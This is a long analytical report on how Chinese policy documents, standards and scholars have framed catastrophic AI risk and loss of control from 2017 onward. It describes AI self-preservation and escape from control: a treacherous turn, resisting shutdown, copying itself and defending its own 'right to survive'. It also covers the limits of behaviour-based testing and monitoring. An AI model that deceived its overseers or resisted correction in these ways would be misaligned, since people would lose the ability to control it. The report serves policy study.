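# How Chinese scholarship and policy documents have framed catastrophic AI risk since 2017

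## What do Chinese documents mean by AI safety, loss of control and catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause death or destruction on the scale of a major disaster. Most discussion concerns people losing the ability to direct or stop an advanced AI system, or someone using AI to make weapons capable of mass killing. Chinese officials, standards drafters and scholars have written about AI's dangers in growing detail since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. Most of China's binding AI rules since then cover matters other than catastrophic risk, mainly what AI systems may publish.

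The Chinese word for safety also means security, and the word for loss of control has no settled meaning in AI, so both terms can be hard for outsiders to interpret. The same warning also carries far more weight from the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party than from a law professor.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, separates the two by the direction of harm, a distinction borrowed from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the damage a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the damage that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. The two often overlap, as when a cyberattack makes a train's brakes fail, but engineers study them with different methods and collect different evidence.

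Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car to show why using *anquan* for both safety and security causes problems. The car's makers argue that they have a remedy for every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and alters how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call this simply an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards without asking for an analysis of attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using another existing word, *anbao* (安保), for security. The proposal leaves official titles unchanged, including those of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, so the ambiguity will remain in the most important texts.

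Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that *anquan* covers extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and "content security", meaning the control of politically or legally forbidden output. China's first two sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to stop the spread of material that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. A company could therefore pass an official "safety" evaluation without anyone having tested whether its model could escape control or help to make a weapon.

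Chinese officials can use the word *anquan*, which is part of the name of the Ministry of State Security, for very different dangers. In September 2026, for example, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers working on some of the dangers that researchers at the American developer Anthropic had raised. A day later, The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reported a warning from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

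Some critics conclude that the political meaning of *anquan* undermines its other meanings. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which examines standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025, calls key aspects of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair objection to a standard that tests for forbidden speech, but it does not establish what *anquan* means in other texts, where context often makes the meaning clear.

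In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, issued a decision that included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section briefly mentions AI-generated content. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public rather than chatbot censorship. The decision does not specify which threats. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, dealt more directly with the safety of large models.

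### Shikong: loss of control

*Shikong* (失控) is the ordinary Chinese word for something getting out of hand. In AI it can refer to a machine that escapes human direction altogether, or to much smaller failures. The fullest attempt to define it comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose glossary work has a diplomatic purpose. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records a February 2025 meeting in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as part of a series of unofficial talks on AI and international security. The two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms and exchanged definitions of nine.

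Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* added an entry on loss of control in December 2025. The entry's author, Li Qiang, directs an institute of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Writers usually treat it as the opposite of control, so its definition depends on what control means. Li draws on general reference works to define control as a person's ability to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course.

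Li then distinguishes two dimensions of loss of control. In one, the system no longer works according to set rules or human wishes. In the other, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either is enough under the working definition, which counts an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. A delivery robot that keeps taking the wrong turning therefore meets the first condition, even though anyone can switch it off. Only the second condition comes close to what researchers usually fear from advanced AI.

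Some Chinese documents use "loss of control" even more broadly. A white paper on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) applies it to an agent that leaves its preset course, with unpredictable physical results. Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition of a national guidance document on AI risk, applies it to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In that case, the model may do exactly what its user asks, but society loses control over dangerous knowledge. English-speaking specialists would normally call this misuse and count it separately, usually under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The Chinese list includes missiles instead of radiological weapons.

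Li also borrows two tests from international law, which courts use to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of others. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its operations. "Effective control" is a stricter test, which requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests. The choice of test would matter because a company that sets an agent's goals and limits, then leaves it to work for a week, might have overall control of the agent but not effective control of any single step.

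Li does not describe a systematic search of the literature, so the finding of "no established definition" rests on one specialist's judgment. That judgment is believable, and the problem is not limited to China. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) starts from the lack of a usable definition in the international literature and proposes degrees of loss of control instead.

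Chinese officials have been more exact about weapons. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) reproduces the Chinese government's 2022 position on autonomous weapons, which treats a weapon as "unacceptable" when it has at least five features. It must be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Three of these features describe an absence of control in terms that an inspector could check. However, the criteria apply only to weapons, and because a weapon must meet all five, one that can be stopped after it starts does not count as "unacceptable".

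### Catastrophic, existential and social risks

Sources differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) sets the threshold at the scale of a major natural disaster, which it puts at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The figure is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with a Californian law on AI. *About AI Risk*, by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reserves the term for risks to human wellbeing on a global scale. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed a hundred people would be a catastrophe by the first definition but not the second.

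Existential risks are the most serious catastrophic risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. The Center for AI Safety's definition also includes risks that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. China's Framework 2.0 uses its own wording in a principle on loss-of-control risks that threaten the "survival and development of humanity". The term "extreme risks" covers both catastrophic and existential risks.

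Official plans have so far mostly used the language of disasters. Zhang and colleagues note that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The other items on the list support that reading, but the listing doesn't show what kind of AI incident the planners had in mind.

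Ethics and social harms form a different class, which includes discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots. These harms usually build up through many separate injuries, and governments address them with familiar tools such as labor and consumer law. They are not necessarily smaller, since mass unemployment could hurt more people than a poisoning. Content security overlaps with this class when it covers material that misleads readers, such as a false rumor about a medicine, but its rules can also prohibit an accurate account of a banned subject even if it harms no reader.

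The choice of category can also serve an interest. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published by CISS, argues that the apparent international consensus on AI risk hides a paradox. A newspaper version, the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models (the most capable ones) presents American companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of ethics builds on Europe's experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that may serve China's interests too.

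### Which documents carry weight

A handful of institutions produce most of the relevant texts.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of the internet, data and AI.
- TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It works under the CAC's guidance and writes many of China's AI safety standards.
- The industry ministry, in full the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and much of the technology sector.
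- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is that ministry's research institute and think tank.
- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the state's main research academy for the social sciences, directly under the State Council.

The Library of Congress (2014) advises readers to judge a Chinese legal document by its issuer as well as its title, because words such as "measures" and "opinions" are not informative on their own. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks binding texts, placing laws above the State Council's administrative regulations, and those regulations above the rules of individual departments. A department may not add to citizens' or companies' obligations without a basis in a higher-ranking text. Party documents are not part of this legal ranking, but they come first politically, and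 Article 3 of the same law places legislation under the Party's leadership.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | Central Committee, Politburo, Xi Jinping | Political direction for the whole state | Third Plenum decision, 2024 |
| Laws and administrative regulations | National People's Congress; State Council | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 |
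| Departmental rules | CAC, ministries | Binding, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Recommended national standards | Standards authorities; TC260 drafts many | Voluntary | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Guidance frameworks | TC260 and partners | None in law | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT, CISS and others | None | CISS glossary |
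| Journal articles | Individual scholars | None | A 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence co-written by the computer scientist Gao Wen |

The same wording can gain authority when a higher-level body repeats it. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, which Sheehan describes as soft law from a single ministry. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023, making it a principle of the top leadership. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also treats study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, as possible signals of what senior leaders consider important.

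Documents lower in the hierarchy can have more practical influence than their legal force suggests. Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)*, organizations must follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. But GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, contains concrete criteria for the assessment that public chatbots must pass before release under the CAC's binding rules, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. The Framework has no legal force, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a preview of standards and perhaps regulations, because within four months of the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan for turning it into standards.

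Reports and articles are not binding, and their value as evidence depends on who wrote them. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers writes that experts close to the state commonly study a new technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and recommend what regulators should do. Such writing can be an early sign of policy. Some scholars also have unusual access to China's leaders. Gao Wen, for instance, has led a Politburo study session on AI.

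Chinese documents with less political authority tend to describe AI risks in more detail. The Third Plenum gave AI safety a single clause, whereas Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. The leaders' statements therefore reveal little about what they fear, but an account based only on the detailed texts would overstate how far the state has committed itself.

### Three questions for any document

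Three questions help track these differences. Does the document name an extreme risk in words that could not also describe hacking or forbidden speech? Where does it place that risk among the others it discusses? What action does it call for, which body is responsible, and what is the penalty for neglect?

The CISS entry on loss of control easily passes the first test. Li quotes Framework 2.0 on a future AI that suddenly leaps in ability, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Li's own definition is much looser, so on its own it is weak evidence of concern about extreme risk.

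The entry is a glossary article about one term, and it never compares runaway AI with unemployment, fraud or political content. Its length and seriousness therefore cannot show that Chinese experts rank loss of control first among AI risks.

The third question is harder to answer because the entry does list measures: principles for trustworthy AI, monitoring and emergency response, controls on the end use of AI in weapons-related fields, and regular testing by developers. It also lists "guardrails" that filter a model's inputs and outputs. These might stop a chatbot from printing forbidden text but would do little against a system that had copied itself elsewhere. Li draws the measures largely from Framework 2.0, so they carry no legal force, and the entry names no agency to enforce them. The two language versions differ on testing. In the English text, developers "will be required" to test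 regularly for a potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence (开发者定期进行测试) means "developers conduct tests regularly" and has no word for "required".

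## What did Chinese policy and scholarship say about extreme risk between 2017 and 2022?

Between 2017 and 2022, Chinese policy documents mentioned the dangers of very advanced AI in only a few sentences, with no responsible agency, deadline or penalty attached. Some scholars went much further. In 2021 a team at Peking University warned of catastrophe in terms taken largely from Western books, and observed that Chinese researchers and companies cared more about developing AI than about making its most advanced forms safe.

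### The 2017 national plan

The earliest of these documents, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017), set out how China would become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan, which runs to more than ten thousand words in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), concerns research, industry, infrastructure and talent.

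One paragraph near the start deals with risk, following others on AI's role in international competition, economic growth and public services. It lists changes in employment, effects on "legal and social theories", violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms, "and other problems". The drafters expected consequences for government, economic security, social stability and global governance, but they named no extreme risk.

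The paragraph ends with a call to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", a phrase that recurs in later documents. The plan doesn't define it. "Safe" translates the broad term *anquan*, and "controllable" describes the development of the technology rather than a machine that might resist its operators. The grammar alone is weak evidence, but a later passage on supervision supports the same reading. There the drafters asked officials to focus on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term, so that AI's development would stay "secure and controllable". By then, many foreign researchers were using "long-term risk" to mean the risk from superintelligent machines.

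In practice, the formula amounted to a list of supervisory tools. The plan called for research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, an early-warning system, and oversight of algorithms from design to use. It also called for heavier penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. Finally, it called for methods to evaluate AI systems' risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produces a given output). Regulators could later apply these methods to dangerous capabilities, although the plan does not mention that use.

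Law and ethics had a timetable of their own, in vaguer terms than the one for industry:

| Target year | Law, ethics and safety | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | First system of laws, norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI *anquan* | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies | Over 1 trillion yuan |

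The goal of building capabilities to assess and control AI by 2025 matters most for extreme risk, because a government that cannot test AI systems is unlikely to know which ones are dangerous. The immediate legal priorities were more ordinary. The drafters wanted safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, which were closest to wide use, to lay a foundation for "rapid application". They also asked for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security.

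The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in part of a sentence on diplomacy, which commits China to studying "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision". Alienation (异化) is a familiar Marxist term for people's own creations coming to dominate them, so the drafters may have been thinking of machines that turn against their makers. They may equally have meant the effect of robots on workers and social life. The plan does not explain the phrase, assign the study to an agency or set a date for it.

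Elsewhere the drafters treated superhuman ability as a goal. They wanted hybrid systems, combining people and machines, whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and sensors that outperform human senses. The hybrid approach includes research on designs that keep a person "in the loop", but the drafters presented it as a way to increase capability.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to "at least 2017". The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. It cites only the plan for that date, and all the other statements it cites are from 2023 or later. The claim is correct as worded, because the plan commits China to taking an active part in global governance, but that commitment doesn't show that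 the government was already worried about losing control of AI.

Chinese officials and analysts knew about the foreign debate. An early white paper on AI *anquan* from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, traces public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017 (excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). A briefing for top officials, available in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, begins with the field's history since its birth in 1956, then covers the national AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany and other countries.

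### Principles and norms, 2019 to 2021

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) explicitly mention superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, led the release on May 25 that year. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the other backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles were thus a voluntary statement by scientists and companies, with no legal force.

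The last of the fifteen principles, "Long-term Planning", addresses extreme risk. It encourages scientists to keep studying the potential dangers of superintelligence, augmented intelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. It also calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. The principle is two sentences long and makes up about a twentieth of the text, most of which concerns fairness, privacy, consent, employment and the sharing of benefits.

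Two other principles are somewhat relevant. One is international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", a common worry among people who fear extreme risks. The other, on controlling risks, is that developers should make systems more robust, reliable and controllable. It distinguishes the safety and security of the AI system itself from safety for the environment in which it operates, much as engineers now want to do within *anquan*.

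On June 17, 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing principles appeared, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles. The English text of *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, repeats a phrase from the 2017 plan but applies it to AI itself, which should now be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The fifth principle adds some technical detail. Under it, AI systems should become more transparent and explainable, resist tampering, and gradually allow people to audit, supervise and trace what they do.

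The committee addressed future risks in the last sentence of its last principle, which calls for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Like the Beijing principles, it adds that AI should always benefit society, but it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The overlap suggests that the committee may have borrowed the idea from the Beijing principles and dropped the most speculative terms, though the documents do not show how the wording came about.

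The same committee then released its ethical norms on September 25, 2021. They contain 25 articles and the period's plainest demand for human control. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, renders it as "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Another translation, in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from diplomacy on autonomous weapons. CSET's version lacks the word "meaningful", so the English phrase is weak evidence that the committee had weapons in mind.

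The sentence ends an item about people's choices, which says they should be able to accept or refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and shut an AI system down at any time. Much of this is consumer protection, such as a bank customer's right to insist on dealing with a person. The right to shut a system down goes further, because an AI that resisted shutdown would violate it, but the norms do not require developers to show that shutdown would work.

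The rest of the text is also mainly concerned with ordinary harms. According to Article 1, the norms are meant to promote fairness, harmony and *anquan* and to avoid bias, discrimination and leaks of private information. The official announcement describes society's ethical concerns in similar terms. Article 8 calls for risk monitoring and early warning, mainly to manage "ethical risks". Under Article 17, suppliers should plan for emergencies, prevent systemic failures and help the relevant bodies to intervene in AI systems when necessary. These precautions would be sensible for any dangerous system. The demand for human control was more explicit in 2021 than in 2019, but nothing in the 2021 text corresponds to the committee's 2019 sentence on future, "increasingly advanced AI".

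The norms also had little force because, as CSET points out, they specify no means of enforcement and no punishment for violations. AGORA classifies them as proposed but not enacted, although Article 25 brings them into effect on publication. This disagreement makes little practical difference without penalties.

Technical standards from the same period have a similar emphasis. In January 2021 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines on AI's "ethical security risks". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists these risks as damage to social values, infringement of individual rights, unfairness and blurred responsibility. In *China standardises AI ethics*, the law firm Freshfields describes the general principles as familiar from documents in Singapore, Hong Kong and Europe, but highlights some specific advice, including failsafe mechanisms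 that allow manual intervention. These mechanisms are useful when a system malfunctions and, to some extent, when it does not follow instructions. China's first binding rules on AI, which covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, addressed other problems.

### Early academic warnings

Scholars had more freedom to speculate. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the public statements of three leading scientists, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" and expected such machines to improve themselves repeatedly. He was largely hopeful, imagining that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that nobody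 yet knew whether "angels or devils" would arrive.

Some warnings had become more severe by 2020. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote a passage from that year by Fang Binxing, a prominent cybersecurity expert with no obvious connection to the ethics committees. Fang imagined loss of control in its most serious sense, with AI systems that come to defend their own "right to survive", harm people to protect themselves and become "autonomous systems that can fight against human beings".

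Two articles in the August 2020 issue of the *Journal of Engineering Studies* addressed extreme risks from technology. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), described "strong AI" as the major AI risk of the future and argued that existing governance would struggle to contain it. Wang expected ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation to fail, and also mentioned technological terrorism. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Safety"), discussed advanced technologies in general and argued that all of humanity's defenses against them had serious holes. He called for a shift from reckless competition to sustainable innovation and cooperation.

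Both authors worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, and the same project on the social risks of technology funded their work. Their articles are therefore better evidence of one active research group than of a national movement. Wang's subtitle calls AI risk a research field that urgently needs development, which suggests that few others in China were working on it.

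### The Peking University paper

The fullest Chinese treatment of AGI's dangers in these years was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. It appeared on June 1, 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the work through an advisory project on AI. The project's title refers to AI *anquan* and to 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable") technology, a common policy phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. "Controllable" could therefore mean independence from other countries as well as control over a machine.

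Liu and colleagues knew that many in their field doubted AGI would arrive soon or thought researchers should leave it alone. They cited an exchange in the China Computer Federation's magazine in early 2018. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, argued that mainstream academia does not pursue AGI and that researchers should not actively work on it. Huang Tiejun replied the following month that people cannot remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. Liu and colleagues concluded that AGI brings both opportunities and risks, and that developers need safeguards and codes of conduct.

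They identify three sources of risk:

- **Models that people cannot explain.** If doctors do not know which factors a diagnostic system considers, they can judge its reliability only from statistics.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its hardware, and a stock-market crash that the authors blame on a faulty assumption in a computer system.
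- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** An AGI could redesign itself, become better at doing so with each round, and leave human understanding far behind. The authors think a conscious AGI would be especially hard to control.

Only the last of these is specific to AGI. The paper also relies on a doubtful link between consciousness and disobedience, since a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without being conscious.

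Their method of assessing risk has three parts. Capability concerns how close computers are to designing intelligence without human help, which the authors regard as a critical point. Motivation concerns whether a system that surpasses people in every ability would still obey them. The authors borrow the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Behavior concerns what people can learn by watching a system. The authors compare humans to an employer and the AGI to an employee who can change strategy to suit the situation. A system's good conduct in early tests would therefore reveal little about its later reliability, so they warn that methods based on observing behavior may fail. This is their most useful argument because it applies to any policy that relies on testing a model before release.

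For the research stage, they recommend better theories of how models work, strict limits on the system's underlying values, and common standards for design, training, data and safety. Explicit rules would restrict what an AGI may do, and a separate monitoring system would check its actions and interrupt any that conflicted with human values. For the stage when people use AGI, they discuss preventing human misuse and design errors, choosing the system's motives in advance, and giving it human values. They also want more international cooperation and more trained specialists.

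The authors acknowledge that several of these remedies might not work. Rules cannot cover every situation, and a machine given a goal such as making people smile could stimulate their facial muscles. A system with acceptable motives might lose them as its abilities grow. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds further problems. The authors propose evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they conclude that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating an entire brain. The essay calls this part "a ramble of some related thoughts". The paper's conclusion also asks that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, whereas an earlier section recommends building AGI that learns how to learn.

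The paper's best-known sentence is also in the conclusion: if an intelligence explosion follows once AI reaches a certain level, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. The paper calls for humanity to design a controlled explosion, with starting conditions that keep the consequences acceptable. It does not call for a ban or a pause.

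This passage closely follows *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who opens a chapter on controlling AI by asking whether people could arrange the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion to avoid catastrophe. Bostrom addresses the question to readers who suspect that catastrophe is the default outcome, while the Chinese authors treat it as inevitable. They also took from Bostrom the treacherous turn, four ways of choosing an AI's motives and the steps of brain simulation. Their other foreign sources include Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Asimov's *I, Robot* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning.

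Because the sentence is borrowed from Western literature, it shows only that well-placed Chinese scientists had read that literature and took it seriously enough to put it before their country's main engineering academy. It is not an independent Chinese finding that catastrophe is likely, and it was not government policy. Gao Wen had access to the top leadership, but he led the Politburo study session on AI in 2018, before the paper existed.

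### Did Chinese interest begin with ChatGPT?

Chinese experts were discussing extreme AI risk before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though Chinese interest in the subject is often dated to the period after that. Huang had written about superhuman machines seven years before the release, and the Beijing principles mentioned superintelligence in 2019. The Peking University paper had been in print for almost eighteen months when ChatGPT came out.

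The claim is much stronger as a statement about priorities. Liu and colleagues wrote that China lagged behind the international frontier in AGI safety research. Their paper had little visible influence on other scholars. The journal's website records nearly 5,800 visits but no citations, though the citation count must be incomplete, because Wasil and Durgin quote the paper.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety grew rapidly after ChatGPT. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier AI, meaning mainly large models and AI for scientific research. The average rose from 6 a month over seven months of 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the following six. However, the count begins in April 2023 and leaves out research on smaller models, which was most of what existed earlier, so it does not show how much safety work Chinese researchers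 were doing before ChatGPT.

The statements collected by Wasil and Durgin show a similar pattern. In their section on Chinese views of safety, only Fang's warning and the Peking University paper predate ChatGPT. They looked for prominent figures and did not search systematically, so they could easily have missed obscure early articles such as Wang's.

The vocabulary was also less settled than it may now appear. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he meant that neural networks are hard to control, and he worried most about deepfake fraud. He dismissed the risk of people misusing AI to create weapons. The principles and norms of 2019 and 2021 contain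 general bans on malicious use but do not mention that risk. Before ChatGPT, Chinese researchers and officials thus discussed AI-aided weapons of mass destruction even less than loss of control.

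## What have Chinese leaders and diplomats said about loss of control since 2023?

Since 2023, first a Chinese ambassador at the United Nations and later Xi Jinping have warned in speeches that people could lose control of AI. Xi mostly repeated older wording. The clearest new content was in a November 2026 article in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, which warned that AI could threaten human survival. None of these speeches and texts set a binding limit on developers or named an agency to enforce one.

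### From the Security Council to the Politburo

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, raised loss of control at a Security Council briefing on July 18, 2023. In the remarks MIRI quotes, he wanted to "prevent this technology from turning into a runaway wild horse". He called for risk warning and response mechanisms, and asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. He also wanted closer testing throughout AI's life cycle, so that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments".

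The science ministry's 2021 norms had already given users the right to shut down an AI system, but Zhang was concerned with humanity's ability to stop the technology, which is closer to what researchers fear. He may have been thinking mainly of weapons, though, since the Security Council deals with war and peace and he mentioned killing machines in the same passage. Zeng Yi, the scientist who led the drafting of the Beijing principles, was blunter in his own briefing to the Council and spoke of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". But he was speaking as an expert, while Zhang, as an ambassador, was presenting the government's position.

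Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opens by saying that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". The initiative demands that AI always remain under human control, and Xi repeated the Chinese phrase for this (始终处于人类控制之下) word for word in 2026. The foreign ministry's Chinese text deals first with human welfare, national sovereignty and the use of AI to manipulate opinion in other countries. It then asks states to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs from misusing AI, but does not mention what such groups might build with it.

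The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight, in July 2024, put the Central Committee's authority behind AI safety but did not describe the danger. The next statement from a top leader came from Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025. He warned of a "gray rhino", a term for a highly probable but neglected danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that top officials have rarely used the term for a specific risk, and that its earlier uses in finance coincided with government action.

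In the passage that MIRI quotes, the rhino is what the world will face if countries continue their "reckless competition". Ding was therefore warning about a race between states, which the Beijing principles had already criticized in 2019, rather than about runaway AI. The warning also fits China's complaints about American export controls, as Concordia AI acknowledges. Ding went on to compare safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must be able to trust before speeding up on a highway, so he was recommending safety partly as a means to faster development.

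On February 28, 2025, the Politburo held a study session on public safety. The official account grouped AI with natural disasters, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and recommended preventing such dangers in advance. The grouping resembles the Third Plenum's, which supports Sheehan's view that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But none of the other dangers on the list resembles a machine that resists its operators, and governments have long experience with most of them.

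A second session, on April 25, was devoted to AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi called for development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and stressed national mobilization, self-reliance and practical applications. He also called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the official summary does not mention loss of control.

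Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI that month. In July he told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. He may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, but the summary of the session doesn't mention it.

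Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, opened the July 2025 conference and said that humanity should always control AI. The government did not publish his full remarks. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Its safety measures include risk assessments, emergency response, shared platforms for tests that countries would mutually recognize, an international system for sharing threat information, and more research on interpretability. These measures are more detailed than anything Zhang Jun had proposed. A government that feared losing control of AI would want them, but they would be equally useful against hackers or faulty software. The plan puts no particular body in charge of them.

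The Action Plan's standing is also unclear. MIRI treats it as a statement by the foreign ministry, which posted the text. Concordia AI stresses that it appeared under the conference's name and did not come directly from the central government.

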